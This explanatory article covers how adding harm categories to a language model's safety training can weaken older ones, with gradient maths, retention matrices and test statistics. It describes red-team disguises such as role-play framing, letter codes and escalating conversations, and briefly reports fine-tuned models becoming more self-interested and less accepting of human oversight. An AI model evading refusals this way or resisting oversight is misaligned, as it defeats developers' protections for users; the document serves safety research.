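# Adding New Harm Categories to a Generative Model's Safety Training Without Losing Old Ones

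## How training on one harm category can weaken another

A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, first learn from an enormous amount of text, and at that stage little stops them from answering requests for help with fraud or violence. Developers then add safety training, which trains the model further on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. A written safety policy sorts the harms into harm categories, such as hate speech, fraud and self-harm.

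When users and testers find harms that the developer did not foresee, the developer adds a category to the safety policy and trains the model again. The new training changes the same network that learned the earlier categories, and it can damage what the network learned. A safety regression is a fall in correct safety behaviour on an existing category after an update.

### The update loop

In what the industry calls the "break-fix" cycle, testers try to make the model misbehave, the training team writes examples that correct the failures and trains the model again, and the testers start over. Companies often run this cycle before a release, according to *PyRIT* (2024), a paper on an open-source tool that automates such tests.

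*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives a fuller account, covering a family of Microsoft language models. Microsoft assembled safety examples, partly from public datasets and partly in response to earlier failures, and trained the models on a mixture of these and more general data. It then used automated tests to pick the most promising versions. An independent "red team", whose job is to attack the model, tried to extract harmful content from them, and Microsoft used the findings to shape the examples for the next round.

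Safety training takes a few forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a request paired with a good answer, making that answer more probable. Preference training uses two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training favours the kind that score well. For a harmful request, the good answer is often a refusal, which may include a safer alternative.

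After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content on the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the loop works overall, but weak evidence about regressions, because *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* compares the models only at the start and the end. A category that improved in the second round and got worse in the fourth would still appear as a net gain.

OpenAI used a similar loop in 2025 to add emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) and mental health (covering signs of psychosis, mania and delusion) to its standard safety tests and improve the model's behaviour in both categories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company defined the harms, began to measure them, had outside clinicians review the definitions, retrained the model, and then measured again.

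OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report published with the model, gives scores from before and after the update. Each score is the share of answers that did not break policy in deliberately difficult conversations. Among the new categories, emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 and mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. Some of that rise was to be expected, since OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Ten of the 11 older categories also rose, while extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The addendum gives no margin of error for that small fall, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the new categories from that of the rest of the update. Still, the ten gains show that an update can add new categories without a general loss on the old ones.

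OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, scored slightly below the October model on sexual content, violent content and both of the new categories, though it beat the August model on every category. Early measurements on live traffic suggested an improvement on mental health, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI did not give a cause for the lower scores. If the declines are real, behaviour that the model had learned only weeks earlier was among the first to weaken.

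### New harms and new disguises

A harm category is defined by what someone asks for, and an attack form by how they ask for it. Suppose a tutoring company's chatbot will write a student's take-home exam. The company makes exam cheating a new harm category and trains the model to refuse such requests. If a student then asks for the same exam answers as dialogue in a school play, and the model writes them, the company has discovered a new attack form within an existing harm category.

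The Phi-3 red team tried many disguises of this sort, including simple letter-substitution codes and conversations that begin innocently and gradually escalate. To defend against a new form of attack, a developer has to teach the model to recognise a disguised version of a request it already declines. Adding a new category also requires drawing a new line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and the model may need to learn a new type of response. For example, OpenAI trains its models to reply warmly and encourage contact with other people, rather than refuse, when a user shows signs of emotional reliance. A method that works well for new attack forms may therefore not work for new categories.

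### Forgetting through shared weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training measures how far the model's output is from the desired output as a single number, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The model uses many of the same weights to answer questions about fraud, self-harm and cookery, so an adjustment meant for one subject can also change its answers on the others.

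If the data contain only new material, nothing in the training process protects the old behaviour. The model can then lose behaviour it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the late 1980s. One common remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new round.

Some calculus gives the effect of a single training step. Let θ stand for all the weights and L_old for the loss on an old category. The gradient g_old is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which L_old rises as that weight increases. The gradient g_new is the same list for the new category. A step of training on new data moves the weights against the new gradient:

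θ′ = θ − η g_new

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To estimate what the step does to the old category, multiply each weight's movement by the old slope for that weight, and add up the results:

L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call a positive product "transfer" and a negative one "interference". The relation is symmetric, so if training on the new category hurts the old one, training on the old category at the same point hurts the new one.

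For example, in a toy network with two weights, let the old category be fraud, with g_old = (3, 1), and let η = 0.01.

- **The new training helps.** Suppose the new category is exam cheating, and g_new = (2, −1). The product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the fraud loss changes by about −0.05. The second weight moves the wrong way for fraud, but the first weight more than makes up for it. One can imagine that both categories depend on recognising deception.
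- **The new training harms.** Suppose instead that the new category is emotional reliance, that the examples reward warm engagement, and that g_new = (−2, 2). The product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4, and the fraud loss rises by about 0.04. The model has become a little more obliging in general, fraudsters included.

The numbers and their accompanying stories are invented. In a real model, the sign of the product depends on the particular examples, so a developer would have to measure it.

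The approximation treats the loss as a straight slope, but real loss surfaces curve. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same product for reinforcement learning and shows that the leftover error grows with the square of the distance the weights move. In the exam-cheating case, suppose the fraud loss curves upward equally in every direction, with a second derivative of 20. The curvature then adds ½ × 20 × η² × (2² + 1²), or 50η², to the loss. At η = 0.01 this is 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 gain. At η = 0.2 the straight-line estimate gives a gain of 1.0, but the curvature adds 2.0 to the loss, so the step overshoots and the fraud loss rises by 1.0 even though the direction was helpful.

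The formula is harder to apply in practice for two further reasons. A training run takes many steps, and both gradients change as the weights move, so a product that is favourable at the start may not be favourable by the end. Developers also rarely use the plain gradient as their step, since most optimisers rescale it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) handles this by replacing g_new with the optimiser's actual update direction. If that direction is at right angles to the old gradient, the product is zero and only the curvature error remains.

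Giving each category its own weights would remove the interference, but Riemer and colleagues point out that overlap between weights is also the source of transfer. A model with fully separate weights for each category would learn nothing about fraud from its training on cheating.

### Refusals that spread too far

Training a model to refuse requests in one harm category could also strengthen its refusals in others, because refusals are worded similarly and many harmful requests share features such as an intended victim or a wish to avoid detection. The broad gains in OpenAI's October update fit this idea, although OpenAI did not test it.

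The model uses the same weights for harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives the example "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question. Training that makes a refusal more likely after "How can I kill" will lower the loss on violent requests and raise it on this question. In the formula, the new refusals have a positive product with the old harm category and a negative one with the harmless question. Such training raises the over-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

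*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports both sides of this on XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

Models that refuse more harmful prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones. Llama 3 is an exception, refusing slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and about a fifth as many harmless ones. The table compares models from different developers, so it cannot isolate what happens when one model learns a new category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Safety training commonly causes over-refusal, but this is apparently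 avoidable.

### Safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning

Most research on lost safety concerns a related but different case, in which companies fine-tune finished models for tasks unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic or coding. Afterwards, the models often answer harmful requests they used to refuse. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) explain this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the first task and the fine-tuning data as the second.

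The effect can be large. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, on 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction dataset. The attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 2.1% to 12.7% with randomly chosen examples, to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, and to only 5.8% with examples that had mid-sized gradients. This fits the formula, since a larger gradient increases the size of both the step and the product, whatever the product's sign. Their evidence about gradient direction was much weaker, with modest correlations that differed between models.

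Step size seems to matter too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) dispute that harmless fine-tuning must damage safety. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, they cut the attack success rate of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model from 15.96% to 4.62%, with similar performance on ordinary instructions. They judged answers by searching for refusal phrases, which is a crude method. They explain the result using earlier work on a "safety basin", a region of weight settings within which refusals survive. Bach and colleagues describe safety as holding up well under small changes to the weights, then collapsing abruptly at the basin's edge.

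The mechanism behind these results probably carries over to adding a harm category, but the percentages probably do not. Arithmetic and coding examples train the model to comply and contain few refusals, if any. Examples for a new harm category are largely refusals and careful answers, which should change the shared weights in a much less destructive way. Far fewer experiments have tested this directly.

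### Four causes of an apparent regression

Overwritten behaviour, described above, is one of four possible causes of a lower score after an update, so a lower score alone does not prove that the network forgot anything. Each cause calls for a different response from the developer.

The policy may have changed since the old test was written. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a training method called safe completions, which lets the model give a partial or high-level answer where full detail would be unsafe. A test that counts only refusals as correct would mark many of these answers as failures, even though the model is doing what its developer now wants.

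A lower score may come from a flaw in the test or its grader, or from a change in either between versions. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score of 0.868 on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy permits. Small tests also make scores less reliable. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, o4-mini's lower score on extremist propaganda comes from 30 prompts, of which it correctly refused 28, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Policies, graders and datasets change often enough that OpenAI warns against comparing new scores with those in older system cards.

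Finally, testers may have found new attacks on an unchanged weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company replaced its old test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusals) with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over a whole conversation. A model can do well on the old test and badly on the new one even if its weights haven't changed. The comparison can also make the newest model look better than it is. The fixed jailbreak prompts in the Astra card came from attacker programs instructed to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expects those models to score lower.

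Developers can avoid much of this confusion by keeping the old version and running it on the new test. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it ran its new emotional-reliance and mental-health tests on the August model. If the old version also fails, the weakness predates the update. If the old version passes and the new one fails on the same prompts, under the same policy and judge, and by more than chance would explain, the update probably overwrote the earlier behaviour.

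## Measuring regression category by category

Testing an old model version and a new one on the same prompts shows how the score for one harm category changed. A developer who does this for every version and category can record the scores in a retention matrix, with one row per version and one column per category. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this layout for image classifiers that learned 20 tasks one after another. After each task, they tested the classifier on all 20, including those it had yet to learn.

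### From the matrix to a forgetting score

In the invented matrix below, each score is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model handles correctly.

| Version | Fraud | Self-harm | Exam cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained on fraud | 90 | 62 | 15 |
| 2, self-harm added | 95 | 93 | 20 |
| 3, exam cheating added | 88 | 92 | 91 |

Each column shows one category's scores across versions. The fraud score rose from 90 to 95 when the developer added self-harm, then dropped to 88 when it added exam cheating. The scores for categories not yet added are baselines for later training. Version 1 already handled 62% of the self-harm requests, so the second round of training added 31 points rather than 93.

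Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of a category as its best earlier score minus its present score. Writing a(i, j) for the score of version i on category j, the forgetting of category j at version k is:

F(k, j) = max[a(1, j), …, a(k − 1, j)] − a(k, j)

At version 3, the forgetting score is 95 − 88 = 7 points for fraud and 93 − 92 = 1 point for self-harm. A negative score would mean the category had improved. Exam cheating is new, so it has no forgetting score until version 4.

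Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure the loss from the score just after the model learned the task, which would make the fraud loss only 2 points. Chaudhry and colleagues object that this ignores any improvement after that point. The best earlier score also suits a safety team because one of its own models has reached that level. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies almost the same formula to a sequence of 100 tasks.

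A model that learns very little from an update can also forget very little. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn a new task "intransigence". To measure it, they train a reference model on all the data together, then take its score on the new task minus the updated model's score. If the reference model handled 96% of the exam-cheating requests, version 3 would have an intransigence of 5 points. Protecting old tasks more strongly usually reduces forgetting but increases intransigence, so a developer needs to measure both.

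The matrix also records only whether an answer passed. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) gives the example of two classifiers that mislabel the same sample. Both score zero, even though one gives the correct label a probability of 0.48, just behind the top label at 0.49, and the other gives it 0.05. Likewise, a model that refuses a fraud request 99% of the time and one that refuses it 60% of the time will often both pass if each is tested once. Asking each question several times would expose the weaker refusal.

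### Over-refusal in each category

A model that refused everything would score 100 in every column and show no forgetting. Each category therefore needs a second score, the over-refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For exam cheating, these might be requests to explain last year's exam or write a practice test. If version 2 refused 2% of them and version 3 refuses 25%, version 3 has partly learned to avoid the subject of exams.

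Several public test sets have this paired structure. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest match harmful prompts with harmless ones, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses both. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal, including 1,000 hard ones, and adds 600 toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything. Public sets are unlikely to cover a new category, so a developer adding one will probably have to write the matching harmless prompts.

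Over-refusal has to be measured on prompts that are actually harmless. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language safety benchmark, found that the tendency to give refusal-like answers varies by model and category. But its questions are risky or adversarial, and it warns that the results do not estimate over-refusal on normal requests.

### What an average hides

Suppose a policy has ten equally weighted categories, each scored by the percentage of requests the model handles correctly. After an update, one category rises from 40% to 95%, another falls from 98% to 83%, and the other eight do not change. The average rises by (55 − 15) ÷ 10 = 4 points, even though the failure rate in the category that fell has increased more than eightfold, from 2% to 17%.

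In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in unrelated behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, even though the model had become clearly more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight.

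An average also changes when the set of categories in it changes. If ten categories average 95 and the developer adds an eleventh that scores 40, the average drops to 90 even though the model hasn't changed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling refusals, warns against comparing its averages unless they include the same component tests. A developer who wants a single headline number could report the largest forgetting score in any category next to the average, and keep the full matrix available.

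### How many prompts a category needs

Splitting a test by category leaves fewer prompts for each score. Suppose a category falls from 96% to 92%, and the developer tested each version on a separate random sample of 200 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. For two independent pass rates p₁ and p₂, each from n prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

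SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error of the difference is √[(0.0384 + 0.0736)/200], or about 2.4 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8.6 points to a gain of 0.6. With 2,000 prompts per version, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points, and the same 4-point fall would be clear.

Public safety tests are often much smaller. HEx-PHI has 30 harmful prompts in each of its 11 categories, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). At that size, the margin around the same 4-point fall would be about 12 points. Kaplan calculated that the smallest change his set of 35 harmful requests could detect four times out of five was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Detecting a change that often requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 6.6 points for two independent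 samples of 200 prompts in the example above. Those samples would miss a true fall of 4 points more than half the time.

#### Using the same prompts for both versions

A developer can measure regression more precisely with 200 prompts by giving the same ones to both versions. Some prompts are hard for every version and some are easy, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation by looking only at which prompts changed result.

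In the example, the old version passes 192 of the 200 prompts and the new one passes 184. Suppose ten prompts went from pass to fail and two went from fail to pass. If b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, the paired standard error is:

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n}

This comes to about 1.7 points, which gives a margin of 3.4. The 4-point fall is now slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The ten lost prompts are also worth reading, since they may share a subject or a way of disguising the request.

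Pairing helps only if the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If they had failed on entirely different prompts, with 16 losses and eight gains, the margin of error would be 4.8 points, no smaller than with independent samples.

#### Repeated answers and related prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model tests, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan tested 40 model configurations twice each on self-interest, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. His 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40, as a 5% error rate predicts.

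Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of passing a prompt is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two answers per prompt then cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Miller advises against making the model less random for the test, since that can change its behaviour.

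Related prompts make a test look more precise than it is. A developer might take 20 fraud requests and write each in ten attack forms. If a model that complies with one version of a request tends to comply with the others, those 200 prompts provide little more information than 20. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Developers can avoid this problem by treating each underlying request, with all its variants, as the unit of analysis.

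### False alarms across many categories

A policy with ten categories and two scores for each requires 20 comparisons per update. At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of indicating a change when there is none, so 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. A developer who investigates every apparent regression will therefore spend time on some that never happened.

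Real tests are rarely independent, which lowers this figure somewhat. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared them in all six possible pairs. The simulation produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests. The paper also compares six real models on 1,497 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of tests, and three did after it.

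The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. The paired fall from 96% to 92% would not count as significant, because its p-value in an exact test is about 4%. This strictness is a serious drawback in safety work, where missing a real regression may be worse than investigating a false one.

A developer can instead use the 5% level to flag categories, then retest only the flagged ones on new prompts. An unchanged category has a 5% chance of failing each test, so it has a 0.25% chance of failing both, which is as strict as Bonferroni's correction. The second test can also use many more prompts per category, since it covers only a few categories.

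The forgetting score needs similar care, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be too high. Suppose a model's true score on fraud is 95% in every version, and the developer tests each version on 200 new prompts. The best of five earlier scores will be about 1.8 points too high on average, so the sixth version will seem to have forgotten that much. To avoid this, the developer can rerun the best earlier version alongside the new one, on prompts that weren't used to select it.

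Finding no significant fall does not show that a category is safe, either. If both versions score 96% on separate samples of 200 prompts, the true score could still have fallen by up to about 3 points. Kaplan recommends reporting this largest plausible fall whenever a test finds no change. Whether a fall of that size should block a release is a separate decision.

### Uneven forgetting inside a column

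A category's score is an average over many kinds of request, and a model may forget its safety training much more easily for some kinds than for others. Two studies have measured this unevenness in safety-trained models that were then fine-tuned for other tasks, but neither added a harm category.

#### Fragile examples

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tracked individual safety examples in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In some runs, 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. They repeatedly tested the model on the original safety examples and counted an example as forgotten if the model's answer ever changed from safe to harmful.

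The model forgot about twice as many safety examples when the data included harmful material. The forgotten examples overlapped heavily across the three proportions, and also when the researchers switched the task to mathematics or news classification. Whether a model forgets a safety example therefore seems to depend largely on the example itself rather than on the later task. Some of the counted failures may be due to chance, since a single harmful answer counts as forgetting, but chance alone would not produce such consistent overlap.

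Chen and colleagues used this finding to change the original safety training. They first ran a trial fine-tuning on general instructions with 10% harmful data and used the results to sort the safety examples into "vulnerable" and "invulnerable" groups. They then trained the model again, drawing more examples from whichever group it was handling worse and shifting the weights slightly at each step, so that the safe answers would survive later changes.

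When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, this lowered the average attack success rate across four tasks from 34.5% to 24.8%. On the film-review task, the rate fell from 32.9% to 20.0%, but only to 26.4% without the grouping, so identifying the fragile examples accounts for about half of that reduction. The groups also worked for a Qwen model that was not used to define them. However, an attack success rate of 20% is still high, and the groups are not harm categories. The results imply that a column in a retention matrix may stay steady even though the same few prompts fail after successive updates. A developer could find these prompts by keeping the result for each prompt as well as the totals.

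#### Training order and biased forgetting

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared two training orders, using a Llama 2 model of the same size that had not had safety training. They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three question-answering tasks. The safety tasks were labelling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism after saying something unsafe. For each pair, they trained one model on the safety task first and another on the question-answering task first, then measured how much of its first task each had forgotten.

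In all nine pairs, the score on the first task fell further when that task was the safety one. The average drop was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 points for question answering. Among the safety tasks, the score on social-bias questions fell by 43.5 points after training on school science questions, while the score on responding to criticism fell by only 3.2.

Some of the largest losses may reflect a change in answer format more than a loss of safety. After training on a set of yes-or-no questions, the model labelled toxic statements correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A model that no longer reliably produces those labels could still be able to detect toxicity. Ung and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between tasks affect their results.

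They also broke the losses down by demographic group. They define biased forgetting as the forgetting for one group minus the forgetting for the whole task:

Biased forgetting of group g = F(g) − F(all)

The largest value was 10.1 points. In that run, the model's accuracy on toxic statements fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 points on statements about Muslims. One of the 13 groups will always have the largest gap, even by chance, but the same group came out worst after all three question-answering tasks. If the rankings were random, this would happen less than 1% of the time, although the three runs shared a starting model and a test set, which makes agreement more likely.

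Ung and colleagues nearly restored the model's performance by training it on the safety task again with a random 5% of the original safety data. They left repeated rounds of training to future work, although these would be closer to the update loop for harm categories. Their group measure is easy to adapt, however. A hate-speech column could have a sub-column for each targeted group, and a fraud column could have one for each type of victim, if each sub-column has enough prompts.

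### Keeping the rows comparable

A retention matrix may cover years of updates, and its rows are comparable only if the test conditions stay the same. A fixed set of prompts allows paired comparisons, but it becomes less useful as developers see which prompts the model fails on and write training examples like them. Eventually the score reflects training for the test. *OR-Bench* plans updates for this reason.

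A developer therefore also needs to test both the old and new versions on fresh prompts that the training team hasn't seen. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. When he wrote new questions for the behaviours that had shifted most, the score fell by 12 points. The first estimate came from few questions and was very uncertain, but some shrinkage is normal when a researcher selects a result because it is large.

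The way the developer selects prompts can also bias a comparison. *Localizing Safety Alignment* keeps only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refuses and its untrained counterpart answers. This suits its aim of finding the parts of a network responsible for refusals. In a retention matrix, the same filter would give the old version a score of 100%, so ordinary randomness in the next version would look like forgetting.

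The judge, usually another language model that labels each answer, can also change. *Who Judges the Judges?* describes an answer that faithfully repeats harmful content, which one judge labels safe and another unsafe. Switching from the first judge to the second would make an unchanged model look worse. To prevent this, the developer can store every answer and have the new judge rescore the old ones, so that one judge produces the whole matrix. Kaplan rescored stored answers this way when he wanted a seven-point scale instead of a yes-or-no label.

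Scoring both versions with the same judge cancels the judge's constant error, but its mistakes still shrink the measured regression, so Kaplan's argument that the biases cancel out is only partly true. Suppose a judge misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe ones. If the true rate of harmful answers rises by d, the measured rate rises by (1 − m − f)d. With m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, a true rise of 4 points is measured as 3. If the judge misses a particular kind of harmful answer altogether, a regression confined to that kind will not show up.

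The model's settings matter just as much. One of Kaplan's models can reason step by step before answering. After he fine-tuned it on data that was 75% harmful, it scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A developer who offers both settings needs a retention matrix for each.

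## Retraining on all the data or continuing from the last model

Every new row in a retention matrix requires a new training run, and the developer must choose which weights to start from and which examples to use. In cumulative retraining, the developer trains each version on all the safety data kept so far, old and new. In sequential training, the developer continues training the last version, mainly on new examples. Cumulative retraining should protect old categories better, but it takes more compute and depends on data that the developer may no longer have or agree with.

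### Three ways to train the next version

Suppose a model already handles ten harm categories and the developer wants to add exam cheating. One option is to go back to a copy saved before any safety training and train it on all 11 categories together. That copy has no refusals to forget, but the categories can still interfere with each other during training because they share weights. Many developers train safety and general helpfulness together, as Microsoft did in both training stages of Phi-3, so they would have to repeat the helpfulness training too. Restarting also loses any behaviour that the developer never recorded as examples, such as a hurried fix after a complaint.

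The developer can also start from the current model and train it on all 11 categories. This keeps the general training and the unrecorded fixes, so the old examples only have to preserve existing behaviour. But the new version inherits the current model's faults, such as excessive caution about a particular subject. The model also sees its oldest examples again with each update, and after many updates it may start to memorise them.

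Starting from the current model and training it only on exam cheating takes the least compute, but nothing in that data helps the model retain what it learned about the old categories.

| Choice | Training cost | Risk to old categories | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, all data | Highest, and includes general training | Interference within the run; loss of unrecorded behaviour | Early model, all safety data, general data and training settings |
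| Continue, all data | Grows with every update | Lower, but old faults persist | Last model and all safety data |
| Continue, new data only | Lowest | Highest | Last model, plus old test prompts |

A developer who never trains on old data still needs the old test prompts to fill in the matrix columns for the old harm categories.

#### What the old examples do during training

The formula for a single training step shows how old examples protect a category. Let w be the weight that the training loss gives to old examples, with 1 − w for new ones. A step now follows a blend of the two gradients, and the old loss changes by about:

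−η [w (g_old · g_old) + (1 − w)(g_old · g_new)]

The first product is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and can only push the old loss down. In the earlier toy example, fraud had g_old = (3, 1), emotional reliance had g_new = (−2, 2), and a step on the new data alone raised the fraud loss by 0.04. With equal weights on the old and new data, the bracket becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, and the fraud loss falls by 0.03.

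The blended step slows progress on the new category, whose loss falls by only 0.02 instead of the 0.08 it would have fallen in a step on new data alone. If the model already handles fraud well, g_old starts near zero and the old examples have little effect. Their effect grows once the model begins to handle fraud less well, which is when the developer needs it.

#### How the cost grows

Suppose each category has 1,000 examples and the developer adds one category in each of ten updates. Training on new data alone uses 1,000 examples each time, or 10,000 in total. Training on everything uses 11,000 examples in the first update and 20,000 in the tenth, for a total of 155,000. In general, with N examples at the start, m new ones per update and K updates, the totals are:

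New data only: mK

All data: NK + mK(K + 1)/2

The second total grows with the square of the number of updates, but 155,000 short examples is still a small amount of training for a large developer. Repeating the general training after a restart probably costs far more, and so does checking that the rebuilt model still does everything the old one did.

Accumulated safety data can also make the model too cautious. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which studied ordinary fine-tuning, found that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless queries, and that more examples do not always make it safer. A developer who keeps every old refusal therefore also has to keep enough harmless requests in the training data.

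### When old data is missing or out of date

A company that adapts another developer's open model usually has the weights but not the data used for safety training. Even the original developer may have to delete examples because of a privacy request or an expired licence. Missing data also limits research. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) could test one rival method on only one of their four models because part of the training data it needed was not public.

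Old data can also reflect an outdated policy. If a developer once required a flat refusal to certain questions and now prefers a partial answer, cumulative retraining on the old examples would teach the model to refuse again. Sequential training has the same problem, because the current model learned from those examples and will keep refusing until further training changes its behavior.

The requests usually remain useful, so the developer can keep them and write new answers. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft similarly used GPT-4 to regenerate some of the answers in public safety datasets, though to improve quality rather than to reflect a change of policy. To replace only the outdated answers, a developer needs to record which version of the policy each answer follows.

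### SafePatching and three successive categories

Zhao and colleagues propose SafePatching for developers who have only the current model and some new harmful data. Their last experiment is unusually close to the problem of adding harm categories, because they train a language model on three categories in turn, using only the current category's data at each step.

#### Making the two patches

The method trains two copies of the model in opposite directions on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The first copy is trained by gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update and makes the harmful answers less probable. The second copy gets the usual update, which makes those answers more probable and removes its safeguards against giving them.

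It may seem odd to produce an unsafe model on purpose. Zhao and colleagues reason that a model without safety constraints almost never refuses harmless questions, so the change that removed its inhibitions can help to correct over-refusal. Subtracting the original weights θ from each copy leaves two lists of changes, called patches:

P_safety = θ_ascent − θ

P_over-refusal = θ_descent − θ

The two patches would largely work against each other if both were added in full, so SafePatching keeps only 30% of the entries in each. It chooses some of these by importance, estimated as the absolute value of the entry times the slope of the loss. It favours entries that rank in the top 3% for the safety patch but outside the top 2% for the over-refusal patch, so that the two patches are less likely to change the same important weights. It picks the rest of the 30% at random.

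The final model is:

θ′ = θ + (α P̃_safety + β P̃_over-refusal) / p

The tildes mark the thinned patches, p is the share of entries kept (0.3), and α and β set the strength of each patch. Dividing by p makes up for the dropped entries. Suppose gradient ascent raises one weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and α is 1. The safety patch adds 0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.010 to the weight if the random draw keeps this entry and nothing if the draw drops it, so the average change over many draws is still 0.003.

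Tests with a Llama 2 chat model show why the method needs both patches. The original model gave harmful answers to 31.73% of the requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and refused 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The safety patch alone cut harmful answers to zero but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 98.4%, while the over-refusal patch alone cut those refusals to zero but raised harmful answers to 87.69%. Merging both patches into the model lowered harmful answers to 3.27% and refusals to 5.6%.

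#### Scores after sequential training

Zhao and colleagues ran the sequential experiment on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, using three harm categories from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The first category covered drug abuse, weapons and banned substances; the second covered animal abuse; and the third covered misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. They report using 1,000 harmful examples for training and 100 for testing. They compared SafePatching with three methods that train a model to "unlearn" harmful answers, two based on gradient ascent (GA) and one on negative preference optimisation (NPO).

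The table gives averages over the three steps. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary conversation from 1 to 10.

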